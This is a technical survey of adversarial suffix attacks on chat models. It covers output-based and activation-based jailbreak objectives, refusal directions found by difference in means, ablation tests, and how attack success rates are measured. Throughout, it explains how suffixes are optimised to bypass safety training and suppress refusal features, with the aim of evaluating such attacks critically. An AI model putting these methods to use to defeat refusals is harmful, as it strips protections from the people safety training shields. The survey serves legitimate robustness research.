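# Testing whether adversarial attacks on language models change the internal features they target

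## Background: attack objectives, the refusal direction and three separate claims

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input that someone has altered, usually by automated search, so that the model does what its developers trained it not to do. Usually the attacker wants the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The best-known attacks use the model's output to guide the search, keeping changes that make the wanted text more probable. Some newer attacks instead use the numbers the model computes while producing its output, and try to change a particular internal feature, such as the one associated with refusing. If the model then answers, researchers still need separate evidence that the feature changed and that this change caused the model to answer.

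### Where a chat model's answer begins

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A chat model is a language model further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Most developers add safety training so that the model declines harmful requests. The literature calls this behavior refusal.

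Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts out as a representation of the token alone, and then each layer of the model (there are 32 in Llama-2 7B, 80 in its 70B sibling) reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

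$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathbf{a}_i^{(l)} + \mathbf{m}_i^{(l)}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is what the layer's attention heads bring in from this and earlier positions, and $\mathbf{m}$ is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. An activation is the value of the vector at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

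Chat software wraps each user request in a template, which places a marker before the request, a marker after it and, in most models, another that opens the model's turn. The markers after the request strongly affect refusal, because the model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last of them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on harmful requests with and without these markers. Removing them lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Part of the drop may be due to disruption, since the model never saw this format in its chat training. But the paper also examined activations with the template intact, for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last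 token of the request, these cases grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the template they grouped by whether the model refused.

Refusal also shows up in the first few words of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that, on a benchmark of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Because these openings are so consistent, an attacker who can control the first few words has good reason to hope that the model will then comply.

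### Attacks that aim at the opening words, and attacks that aim inside

An attack from July 2023 had already made a bet on this. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and appended a suffix, a string of tokens that a search program improves by trial substitutions. A search like this needs a number to make small, and that number is the attack objective, or loss. Theirs is an output objective, which means that it depends only on the probability of some chosen output text. The chosen text is an affirmative opening, along the lines of "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the chosen opening of $H$ tokens, the loss is the negative log probability of the opening:

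$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+j} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+j-1}\right)$$

A loss of 3 means the model would produce exactly this opening about 5% of the time, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of an answer rather than a full answer for two reasons. Many different answers would serve the attacker, and the one written in advance may be unlikely for the particular model. A full answer would also fit only one request, and they wanted one suffix that works on many. Their intuition was that once agreement is the most likely start, the model will probably continue in the same way. They made the opening restate the request because a suffix could get a bare "Sure" just by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

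Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 prompts that were not used in the search. Against Vicuna-7B it succeeded on 100% of the training prompts and 98% of the new ones, and against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 88% and 84%. However, the formula does not refer to the rest of the answer or to anything inside the model, so these figures do not show what the suffix did to the model's activations.

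That gap is one motive for the attacks that came later. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, put the complaint in medical terms: the output objective goes after the "symptom" of a jailbreak (a successful attempt to get round a model's safety training) and not the "mechanism" of refusal. They also pointed out that it depends on the first few tokens settling how the answer continues. Their alternative is an activation objective, a loss computed from the model's internal activations. In its simplest form it is

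$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(x) = \left(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}} \mathbf{h}(x)\right)^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and position, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction associated with refusal. The loss is zero when the activation has no component along that direction. Cakar and colleagues hoped for two benefits. A search aimed at the cause of refusal might find more fundamental weaknesses, and since the direction comes from many examples, a suffix that suppresses it might carry over to unseen prompts better than one fitted to particular target strings. They offered both as possibilities, and both are open to test.

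*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, another 2026 paper from a different group, uses the same approach for refusal and other targets. It searches for suffixes that move a model's activations towards a chosen target, one of which points away from refusal. On 22 harmful prompts, the model answered more often with the suffixes than without them, but the effect was much weaker than when the search targeted a direction for German. The search produced a separate suffix for each prompt, so the experiment did not test any suffix on an unseen prompt.

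### How to find a refusal direction

Activation objectives of this kind need a target direction, and most get it using a method that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published in June 2024 in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-source chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For each model they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests as training data, and another 32 of each for validation. The harmful ones came from published test collections, the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They ran the training requests through the model and recorded the activations at every layer and at every template token after the request. For each layer $l$ and position $i$ they then subtracted one average from the other:

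$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This is the difference in means. Its direction shows how the average harmful request differs from the average harmless one at that point in the model, and its length shows by how much. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request gives 160 such vectors, most of which are useless for controlling refusal. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as in whether the model refuses them, and a difference in means reflects all of these differences.

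So Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by what each one did to behaviour. As a quick measure they added up the probability $P$ that the model gives to the tokens that usually open its refusals (for Gemma, just the token "I") and took the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is zero at even odds and positive when a refusal is the likelier start. Two interventions then supplied the test. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the direction while the model runs:

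$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

Activation addition puts the full difference in means on top of whatever is there:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

The quantity that both of them change is the refusal component, the (signed) length of the activation's projection onto the unit direction:

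$$c(\mathbf{x}) = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

Ablation sets $c$ to zero, and addition raises it by $\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert$. For example, suppose that vectors have only two numbers and the refusal direction lies along the first. The activation $(3, 4)$ then has a refusal component of 3. Ablation changes it to $(0, 4)$, while adding $\mathbf{r} = (2, 0)$ to the original activation gives $(5, 4)$. Both leave the second number unchanged. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every position, but add only at the layer the vector came from, across all positions.

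The selected direction was the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest log-odds of refusal on the harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions. First, adding the vector had to make the model more likely than not to begin with a refusal on harmless prompts. Second, ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Third, it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from near the end might only stop the model from producing the word "I". The selected direction came from layer 14 of 32 at the last template token in Llama-2 7B, and from layer 12 of 32 at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3 8B. The direction selected for Llama-3 70B only narrowly met the first condition. Adding it brought the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts to 0.126, barely above even odds, compared with 5.9 in Llama-2 7B.

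This selection step somewhat blurs the contrast between symptom and mechanism, because the direction is internal but was chosen from the candidates using the probability of the first output token.

Arditi and colleagues then validated the direction on complete answers to prompts they had not used to estimate or choose it. Without intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, but with the direction ablated they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the vector made the models refuse ordinary requests from Alpaca. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers built the ablation permanently into each model's weights, scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of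 resistance to common falsehoods, on which all 13 models did worse.

This is good evidence that one direction gives considerable control over refusal in these models, but weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues described their work as more an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract such a direction, and acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later work, including the results of Zhao and colleagues, has strengthened that doubt. Researchers still use the method, with variations. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, from June 2026, estimates its direction from 450 prompts of each class, at layers set by fixed fractions of the model's depth.

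### What counts as a successful attack

Papers on attacks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of prompts whose answers a stated judge counts as successful attacks. With $N$ prompts, answers $y_k$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J(x_k, y_k)$$

The simplest way to judge whether an attack worked is to search the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If one appears, the answer counts as a refusal, and otherwise the attack counts as a success. This method is fast and repeatable, but it makes errors in both directions. Arditi and colleagues show one answer that politely corrects the false premise of a request and another that is confident but useless nonsense. Both would count as successes because neither contains a refusal phrase. They also show an answer that opens with a stock refusal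 and then supplies the harmful material, which would count as a failed attack.

A harmfulness classifier, a second model trained to recognise harmful content, catches most such cases. Arditi and colleagues ran one, Meta's Llama Guard 2, alongside their phrase list and reported both scores. To compare their attack with others, they used the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and noted that judging this may require a human. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers more often use them to check an automated judge. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, from October 2025, a research assistant checked 2,000 answers labelled by a language model and agreed with 98.65% of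 the labels, disagreeing with 27. The set contained 557 successful attacks, so even if all 27 were false successes, the count would fall by less than 5%.

Two success rates are comparable only if the judge and the set-up match, and the set-up can matter a lot. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B's weights, the success rate, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rate was 79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without it. The number of test prompts also matters. At a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 11 with 22.

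### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose, then, that someone has optimised a suffix to lower the refusal component, and reports that it worked. The report could mean any of these:

1. The loss fell on the training prompts, the ones that the search itself used.
2. The feature changed on unseen prompts. On held-out requests the refusal component is lower with the suffix than without it, and lower than a random suffix of the same length would make it.
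3. That change caused the behaviour. The model answers because its refusal component fell.

An attack can succeed at lowering its loss while barely changing the feature on new prompts. In an invented example, a search over 20 harmful prompts finds a suffix that lowers the refusal component from 6 to 1 on every one of them, so the squared loss drops from 36 to 1. The experimenter then appends the same suffix to 100 held-out prompts and finds that the component averages 6 without it and 5.8 with it. The suffix depended on peculiarities of the original 20 prompts.

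A more successful suffix might lower the refusal component on the held-out prompts from 6 to 2, while a random suffix leaves it near 6. The model now answers 40 of the 100 requests, up from 2. The suffix has changed both the feature and the behaviour, but it has also changed thousands of other numbers in the same vector, and the vectors at other positions. To test whether the answers depend on the lower refusal component, the experimenter runs the 100 prompts again with the suffix in place and sets the component back to 6 as the model runs. If the model still answers the same 40 requests, those answers did not depend on the fall in the refusal component, because something else that the suffix changed was enough to produce them.

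The ablation results are causal, but they do not close this gap. Removing the component along the refusal direction at every layer and position stops these models from refusing. A suffix may reduce that component only partly, and only in some places, while changing much else. Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix strongly suppressed the direction in one small model, but a given attack may still work in some other way, even if an experimenter can stop refusal by removing the direction.

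## What a falling attack loss does and does not show

A search computes its loss at every step, so a falling loss is the first evidence an experimenter gets. It shows that the search lowered the loss on the prompts it used. Whether refusal also weakened depends on how the loss is defined, which varies between attacks.

### The forms of an activation objective

We write $c_i^{(l)}$ for the refusal component at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and call each layer-position pair a site. Cakar and colleagues built five losses from these components. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $P$ is the number of positions (suffix included), and $l^*$ and $i^*$ are the layer and position they considered most important. The last column gives what must be true of the model for a low loss to stop it from refusing.

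| Name | Loss | Hypothesis about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single | $\left(c_{i^*}^{(l^*)}\right)^2$ | Refusal depends on one site, and a component of zero there removes it |
| Negative | $c_{i^*}^{(l^*)}$ | Refusal depends on one site, and a component below zero works against it |
| Layer | $\frac{1}{P}\sum_i \left(c_i^{(l^*)}\right)^2$ | Refusal depends on one layer, across many positions |
| Token | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \left(c_{i^*}^{(l)}\right)^2$ | Refusal depends on one position, across many layers |
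| All | $\frac{1}{LP}\sum_l\sum_i \left(c_i^{(l)}\right)^2$ | Refusal is spread over the whole computation |

Cakar and colleagues present the five losses as hypotheses about where in the model refusal is located. But comparing them shows how well a search does with each loss, and a loss with more terms may simply be easier to search. They acknowledge that the All version, which did best by their phrase-based judge, may have done so either because refusal is spread out or because the wider loss gave the search richer gradients to follow.

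The squared loss is lowest when the component is zero, and it penalizes components of $3$ and $-3$ equally. The signed loss has no lowest value, so a search can keep lowering the component to values that no ordinary prompt produces.

Two other forms have turned up in practice. One uses the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction, which is the refusal component divided by the activation's length:

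$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{r}}) = \frac{c(\mathbf{x})}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}$$

The cosine with the refusal direction can fall because the activation got longer. The activation $(3, 4)$ from the earlier example has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis, which is the refusal direction. If a suffix changes it to $(3, 8)$, the cosine drops to 0.35, but the refusal component is still 3.

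The other form sets a complete target activation and measures the squared distance to it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* takes this route, summing over the template positions and over four layers, with a separately estimated direction for each layer. Suppose that the target at one site is the activation without the suffix plus $a\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, where $a$ is negative for an attack on refusal. If the suffix changes the activation by $\Delta$, with a part $\Delta_\parallel$ along the direction and a part $\Delta_\perp$ at right angles to it, then

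$$\lVert \Delta - a\hat{\mathbf{r}} \rVert^2 = (\Delta_\parallel - a)^2 + \lVert \Delta_\perp \rVert^2$$

The hypothesis here is more demanding. It says that the suffix should move the refusal component by a set amount $a$ and leave the rest of the activation alone. The loss adds the squared errors on these two goals, so it can fall even if the refusal component never moves. Suppose $a = -5$ and neither an early suffix nor a later one changes the refusal component. If the early suffix moves the activation 10 units in other directions, its loss is $25 + 100 = 125$. If the later one moves it only 4 units, its loss is $25 + 16 = 41$. The loss has fallen by about two thirds only because the later suffix disturbs the rest of the activation less.

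### How the loss can fall without the intended change

Averages have a similar problem. For example, four sites might have refusal components of 3, 9, 9 and 9, where only the first site determines whether the model refuses. The table compares two possible attacks.

| | Deciding site | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 63 |
| Attack A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14.25 |
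| Attack B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 60.75 |

Attack A cuts the loss by 77% but leaves the deciding site unchanged. Attack B removes the whole component at that site and cuts the loss by less than 4%. A search that keeps the suffix with the lower loss will keep A, even though B does what the attacker wanted. Squaring the components makes this worse, because the sites with the largest components dominate the average even if they don't influence the answer.

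In a real model the Layer and All losses have a more specific weakness. Each position in a transformer depends only on itself and earlier positions, so a suffix can't change anything in the request before it, and the request's terms in the loss stay constant throughout the search. Only the terms for the suffix and the template tokens after it can change. The search can therefore lower the average just by choosing suffix tokens that have small refusal components of their own. The model computes the first token of its reply from the last template token, which is one of perhaps fifty positions in the average. The other positions still matter because attention carries information forward from them, but the average could fall a long way before anything changed at the end of the prompt.

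The Token and All losses also take a direction from one layer and use it at all of them. Cakar and colleagues used the vector from layer 14 of Llama-2 7B, "applied identically to each layer". Arditi and colleagues also used a single direction throughout the model, but they ablated it, which requires a weaker assumption. Ablation stops every layer from writing along that direction, whatever it means there, and they checked the effect on complete answers. A loss uses the direction as a measure, so a component of 4 has to mean roughly the same thing at layer 3 as at layer 14. At layer 3 the model may not yet represent the request as harmful, and the same direction could reflect something else, such as punctuation. If so, part of the fall in the loss comes from a change in punctuation features.

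Zero may also be the wrong target. A difference in means guarantees that, at the site where it was estimated, the average harmful prompt has a larger component than the average harmless one, but not that harmless prompts average zero. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, plotted the components layer by layer and found that harmless prompts were not centred near zero in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though they were noticeably closer to it in Gemma-2b. If harmless prompts average 4 and harmful ones 10, an attack that reaches zero has gone past the harmless average. If harmless prompts average $-6$ and harmful ones $-1$, the squared loss falls as the component rises from $-1$ to 0, which moves the prompt further from the harmless ones.

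Yu and colleagues reported that setting the component to zero significantly degraded the model in small early experiments, possibly because it produced activations unlike any the model normally has. They also noted that zeroing doesn't necessarily stop the model from refusing, so in their own ablations they set the component to its average on harmless prompts. They suggest that Arditi and colleagues may have reported no such damage because the component is already near zero on harmless prompts in Gemma-2b. This can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues also zeroed the direction in Llama-3 8B. Yu and colleagues also estimated their directions differently, using a separate one for each layer, which may contribute to the difference in results. The finding about the component's values on harmless prompts is better supported than the finding about damage, and it is enough to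 make zero a questionable target.

All of these problems would remain with unlimited training prompts, and searching over a limited set adds more. The resulting attack may fit peculiarities of those prompts and do almost nothing on new ones, as in the earlier invented example. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* also describes suffixes that failed on the one request they were built for but succeeded on others.

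An average over prompts can mislead just as an average over sites can. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, point out that a request the suffix has already broken still has some loss left, so a search can keep lowering the average through easy requests while the loss on hard ones doesn't fall. They worked with output losses, optimised suffixes on 20 requests and tested them on 200, using the HarmBench classifier as judge. The final suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 55.0% of the test requests when they picked it by average loss alone, and on 78.7% when they also considered how the losses were spread over the training requests. The gap was smaller for two other versions of the attack, at 15 and 6 percentage points.

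Finally, selection can make the training loss appear to fall even when no suffix works. A search tries many suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest training loss, which is also the one Cakar and colleagues report results for. Suppose that 1,000 suffixes are equally useless, each with an average loss of 10 over all possible harmful prompts, and an experimenter measures them on 25 prompts. If the loss varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5, each measured average has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{25} = 1$. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 3.2 standard errors below the mean, so the selected suffix would show a loss of about 6.8, nearly a third below its true average. On new prompts, its expected loss would still be 10. Real candidates resemble one another, which weakens the effect, but a real search also builds each round on the best suffixes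 from the last, which can strengthen it.

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) paired an early representation-based loss with two search methods. In some cases it got weaker results with AutoDAN, the method whose loss fluctuated more from step to step. The paper speculates that the fall in the loss may often not be the dominant factor with AutoDAN.

### A suffix that met its target and failed

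*Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks*, a September 2024 course project by the pseudonymous Le magicien quantique, shows several of these problems. Arditi and colleagues had found that a successful suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small model. Le magicien quantique asked whether, conversely, a suffix that moves a harmful request away from the refusal direction would make the model answer it.

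The model was Qwen 1.8B. Le magicien quantique first reproduced the earlier results with Arditi and colleagues' code, which gives some reason to trust the direction. The direction came from layer 15 and 32 prompts of each kind, and the loss was the cosine between the model's activations at that layer and the direction. A short suffix, adjusted by hand, cut the cosine from 0.48 to 0.08, but the model still refused. An automated search then reached $-0.00014$, effectively zero, and $-0.05$ in the best attempt, but the model refused every time.

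The project also found that the cosine was highly sensitive to prompt length. A suffix that merely repeated one meaningless letter gave a low value, even though the model still refused. So a good part of the drop from 0.48 may have come from the suffix's length rather than its particular tokens, and there's no way to tell how much without a comparison against filler of the same length.

Le magicien quantique suggested another explanation, that a cosine near zero is normal in a space with so many dimensions. Two random vectors of $d$ numbers have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or roughly 0.02 for 2,000 numbers. A cosine of zero therefore shows only that a prompt is unaligned with the direction, not that it is harmless, and the harmless prompts may well lie elsewhere.

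The project shows that a suffix can reach a very low activation loss without changing the model's refusal. It doesn't show that the refusal direction is unimportant in Qwen 1.8B. The experiment covered one model and a handful of examples, as its author stressed, and the search targeted a single layer. After a suffix lowers the cosine at layer 15, later layers can still write the component back in, whereas ablation prevents this by removing it everywhere.

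It also shows the flaw in the inference that inspired it. Even if every successful suffix lowers the refusal component, most suffixes that lower it may fail. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suffixes make the model comply, and all 20 lower the component. If 400 of the others lower it too, then only 20 of the 420 suffixes that lower it succeed, which is under 5%. The repeated letter suggests that suffixes that lower the component aren't hard to find.

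The same researcher later developed a method that can target several layers at once, and claimed success rates above 80% on four models of up to 3 billion parameters. That would fit the idea that one layer was too narrow a target. However, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports substantially lower rates when the published answers were run through a different classifier, and attributes the difference to the choice of judge. The thesis's own suffixes against refusal did well at getting the model to avoid refusal phrases, but only partly succeeded according to the HarmBench classifier. Perhaps moving the activations in this way removes the usual words of refusal more reliably than it produces a harmful answer, although a phrase list is also an easier test to pass.

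### How well output loss predicts success

Output objectives are older, and there is direct evidence on how closely their loss tracks success. *Snare* (2026), a paper about defending models, describes the output loss as a "differentiable proxy" for a discrete goal. Because an attack either works or doesn't, the attacker can't use success alone to guide a search, and so substitutes a number that changes gradually.

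Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, examined how well the loss predicts whether a suffix works. For one harmful request, they ran Zou and colleagues' search against Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested every suffix the search had considered. Suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work, but some with a low loss failed, and at each step many with a higher loss succeeded. When they repeated this on 30 requests, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 20% of them, while 77% had at least one suffix that worked. On Vicuna-7B, a much easier target, the figures were 93% and 100%.

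The jump from 20% to 77% exaggerates the fault in the loss, because it compares one attempt with many thousands, and any procedure looks better with that many tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports what happens when unmodified harmful requests are sent repeatedly. The success rate is 100% if the judge only looks for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and 42% in an informal manual review. Liao and Sun judged success more carefully, generally requiring both a phrase list and a harmfulness model to count an answer as harmful. They also found an average of more than 12,000 successful suffixes per broken request in Llama-2, so the successes were not flukes. Their result shows that the loss ranks suffixes poorly, but it is less informative about how much an attacker loses by trusting it.

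Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, avoided the problem of unequal tries by measuring a success rate for each suffix. They sampled 50 suffixes at regular points during a search. The most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss, either overall or within the final batch. For the final batch, they checked this with both refusal phrases and the HarmBench classifier. This pilot experiment also suggests that a lower loss does not always mean a more successful attack.

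Both groups blame the first token. The output loss scores each token of the chosen opening as if all the earlier ones were already in place, so the later tokens can look very likely even when the model would never have started down that path. Take an opening of ten tokens and two suffixes. With suffix A, the first token has a probability of 5% and each later one 99%. With suffix B, every token has a probability of 70%. The losses are

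$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\log 0.05 - 9\log 0.99 \approx 3.09, \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = -10\log 0.7 \approx 3.57$$

The search selects suffix A, which is the better choice if the aim is to get these exact ten tokens, since A produces them 4.6% of the time and B 2.8%. But with A the model starts with the agreeable word only 5% of the time, and otherwise probably apologises. With B it starts that way 70% of the time, and may well go on to comply in slightly different words. Liao and Sun saw the pattern of suffix A in their failures. The total loss was low, but the loss on the first token was substantially higher than on the rest, and the model opened with a refusal and kept refusing.

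There is also evidence in favour of the output loss. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) describes an attack in which language models rewrite the prompt and use the output loss as feedback. Successful attempts ended with a lower loss on average than failed ones, though the absolute value could stay high. This fits Liao and Sun's observation that a lower loss makes success more likely. But the successful attempts also started with a lower loss, so some of the association may come from easier requests, which have a low loss and a high success rate before the search begins. To show that a fall in the loss brings success, it would help to compare attempts on the same request that started with the same loss.

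Even a perfect score on the target opening may not be enough, because the model still has to write the rest of the answer. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes answers that repeat the opening but then fail a harmfulness check, for instance by naming a dangerous function in some code and then writing a safe version of it. In other examples, from Zhou and colleagues, the model agrees but then apologises and declines, or keeps repeating the target sentence and never answers.

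The researcher behind the Qwen project later saw this too when running the standard output attack on Gemma 2 2B. After about an hour and a half, the search succeeded in making the model begin its reply with the target text, but the model then quickly turned back towards a harmless response and refused.

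## Checking the direction before using it as a measure

Every attack described so far relied on a refusal direction that was assumed to measure refusal. If the direction measures refusal poorly, a large change along it is weak evidence that refusal changed, even if the change appears across many prompts. The direction therefore needs to be tested before it is used to measure an attack's effect.

### Three tests on unseen prompts

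An experimenter can test whether the direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whether adding it makes the model refuse, and whether removing it stops the model from refusing. All three tests need prompts that were not used to estimate the direction.

The usual score for separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a larger refusal component than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testing on unseen prompts matters because a linear classifier can almost always separate 256 training prompts perfectly when the activations have 4,096 dimensions, even if the labels are random. A high AUROC on new prompts shows that the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it.

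Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a clear case of this in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about real places and things and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question gave a direction that separated them perfectly. But when they added that direction to make the model decline questions about invented things, it declined less often and made up more answers.

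The addition test adds the vector to the model's activations on harmless prompts and counts refusals. If refusals rise, adding the vector is enough to cause refusal. The test should also be run with random vectors of the same length (Galeone and colleagues used 100), because adding any large vector may change what a model does. Someone also has to read the outputs. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a paper about conflicting instructions, describes a steering setting that scored 0.276 on an automatic check while 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

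The removal test uses directional ablation on harmful prompts and counts the refusals that remain. If refusals fall, the model's ordinary refusals depended on that component. This test matters most for an activation objective, because the attack relies on lowering the component to weaken refusal. It too needs a random-direction control. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablated random directions in four Qwen3 models. The 8B and 14B models refused exactly as often as before, but in the 1.7B model the success rate rose from 0.22 to 0.45. Part of ablation's effect on the 1.7B model may therefore be general damage.

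A failed removal test is harder to interpret than a passed one. The direction may be wrong, or it may be right, but later layers may rebuild the signal or another part of the model may produce the refusal without it.

Addition is an easier test to pass than removal, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose refusal really depends on a unit direction $\mathbf{t}$, and the estimate $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ has a cosine of $k$ with it. Adding $s\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ raises the component along $\mathbf{t}$ by $sk$. Ablating $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ from an activation $a\mathbf{t}$ leaves a component of

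$$a(1 - k^2)$$

along $\mathbf{t}$. With a cosine of 0.3, a push of length 10 still raises the true component by 3, which may be plenty to cause refusal. Removing the same direction leaves 91% of the true component in place. An experimenter can make up for a poor estimate by pushing harder, but ablation has no strength to turn up.

### An experiment in which removal gave a different answer

In 2026 an independent researcher ran all three tests on refusal and on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief instead of answering accurately. For each model and behaviour, the researcher estimated one direction as a difference in means and another by logistic regression, which fits a linear classifier. By the researcher's account every direction passed the first two tests, with AUROCs of at least 0.91 on held-out data and a steady response to steering. The removal results varied:

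| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference in means | Removing the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusal rises by 3 points | Refusal falls |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Sycophancy falls | No clear effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Fails | Fails at three of four checkpoints |

The researcher called removal a "necessity check" and argued that the usual routine of detecting and steering leaves it out.

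The researcher counted four model families, but these results come from three. The difference in means had an AUROC of 0.49 on Mistral, so that direction also failed to separate the classes. The finding that neither method was consistently better has more support than the headline claim. The logistic direction did better on refusal in Gemma-2, and the difference in means did better on sycophancy in Llama-3.

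The proposed explanation is that ablating a difference in means may mostly remove another difference between the two sets of prompts, such as formality. To test this, the researcher found the main axis along which prompts of the same class differ, removed it, and re-estimated the direction. In Gemma-2, ablating the new direction lowered refusal by 17 points, whereas ablating the original had raised it by 3. This is decent evidence for the explanation in Gemma-2, but the same correction made the Llama-3 refusal direction slightly worse. The researcher also proposed a rule for deciding when to apply the correction, but chose its threshold using the same data, so the rule still needs to be tested on other models.

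### Ways of estimating a direction

| Method | How it chooses a direction | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one | Interventions, with prompts matched for topic and wording | Includes every average difference between the sets |
| Logistic probe | Fits the weights that best separate the classes | Monitoring, or prompts that vary a lot within each class | May make a poor handle for steering |
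| Gradient-optimised direction | Searches for a vector that changes the output as intended | Finding a strong causal handle when computing time allows | Depends on the target texts used in the search |
| Selection by internal similarity | Picks the candidate that makes one class's activations most like the other's | Models whose refusals don't follow standard phrases | Can only pick from the candidates it has |
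| Iterative nullspace projection | Fits a classifier, removes its direction, and repeats | Finding out how many dimensions carry readable information | Removes what a classifier can read, whether or not the model uses it |

The first two methods are closely related. Let $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the difference in means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within the classes, which describes how prompts of the same class differ from one another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the family

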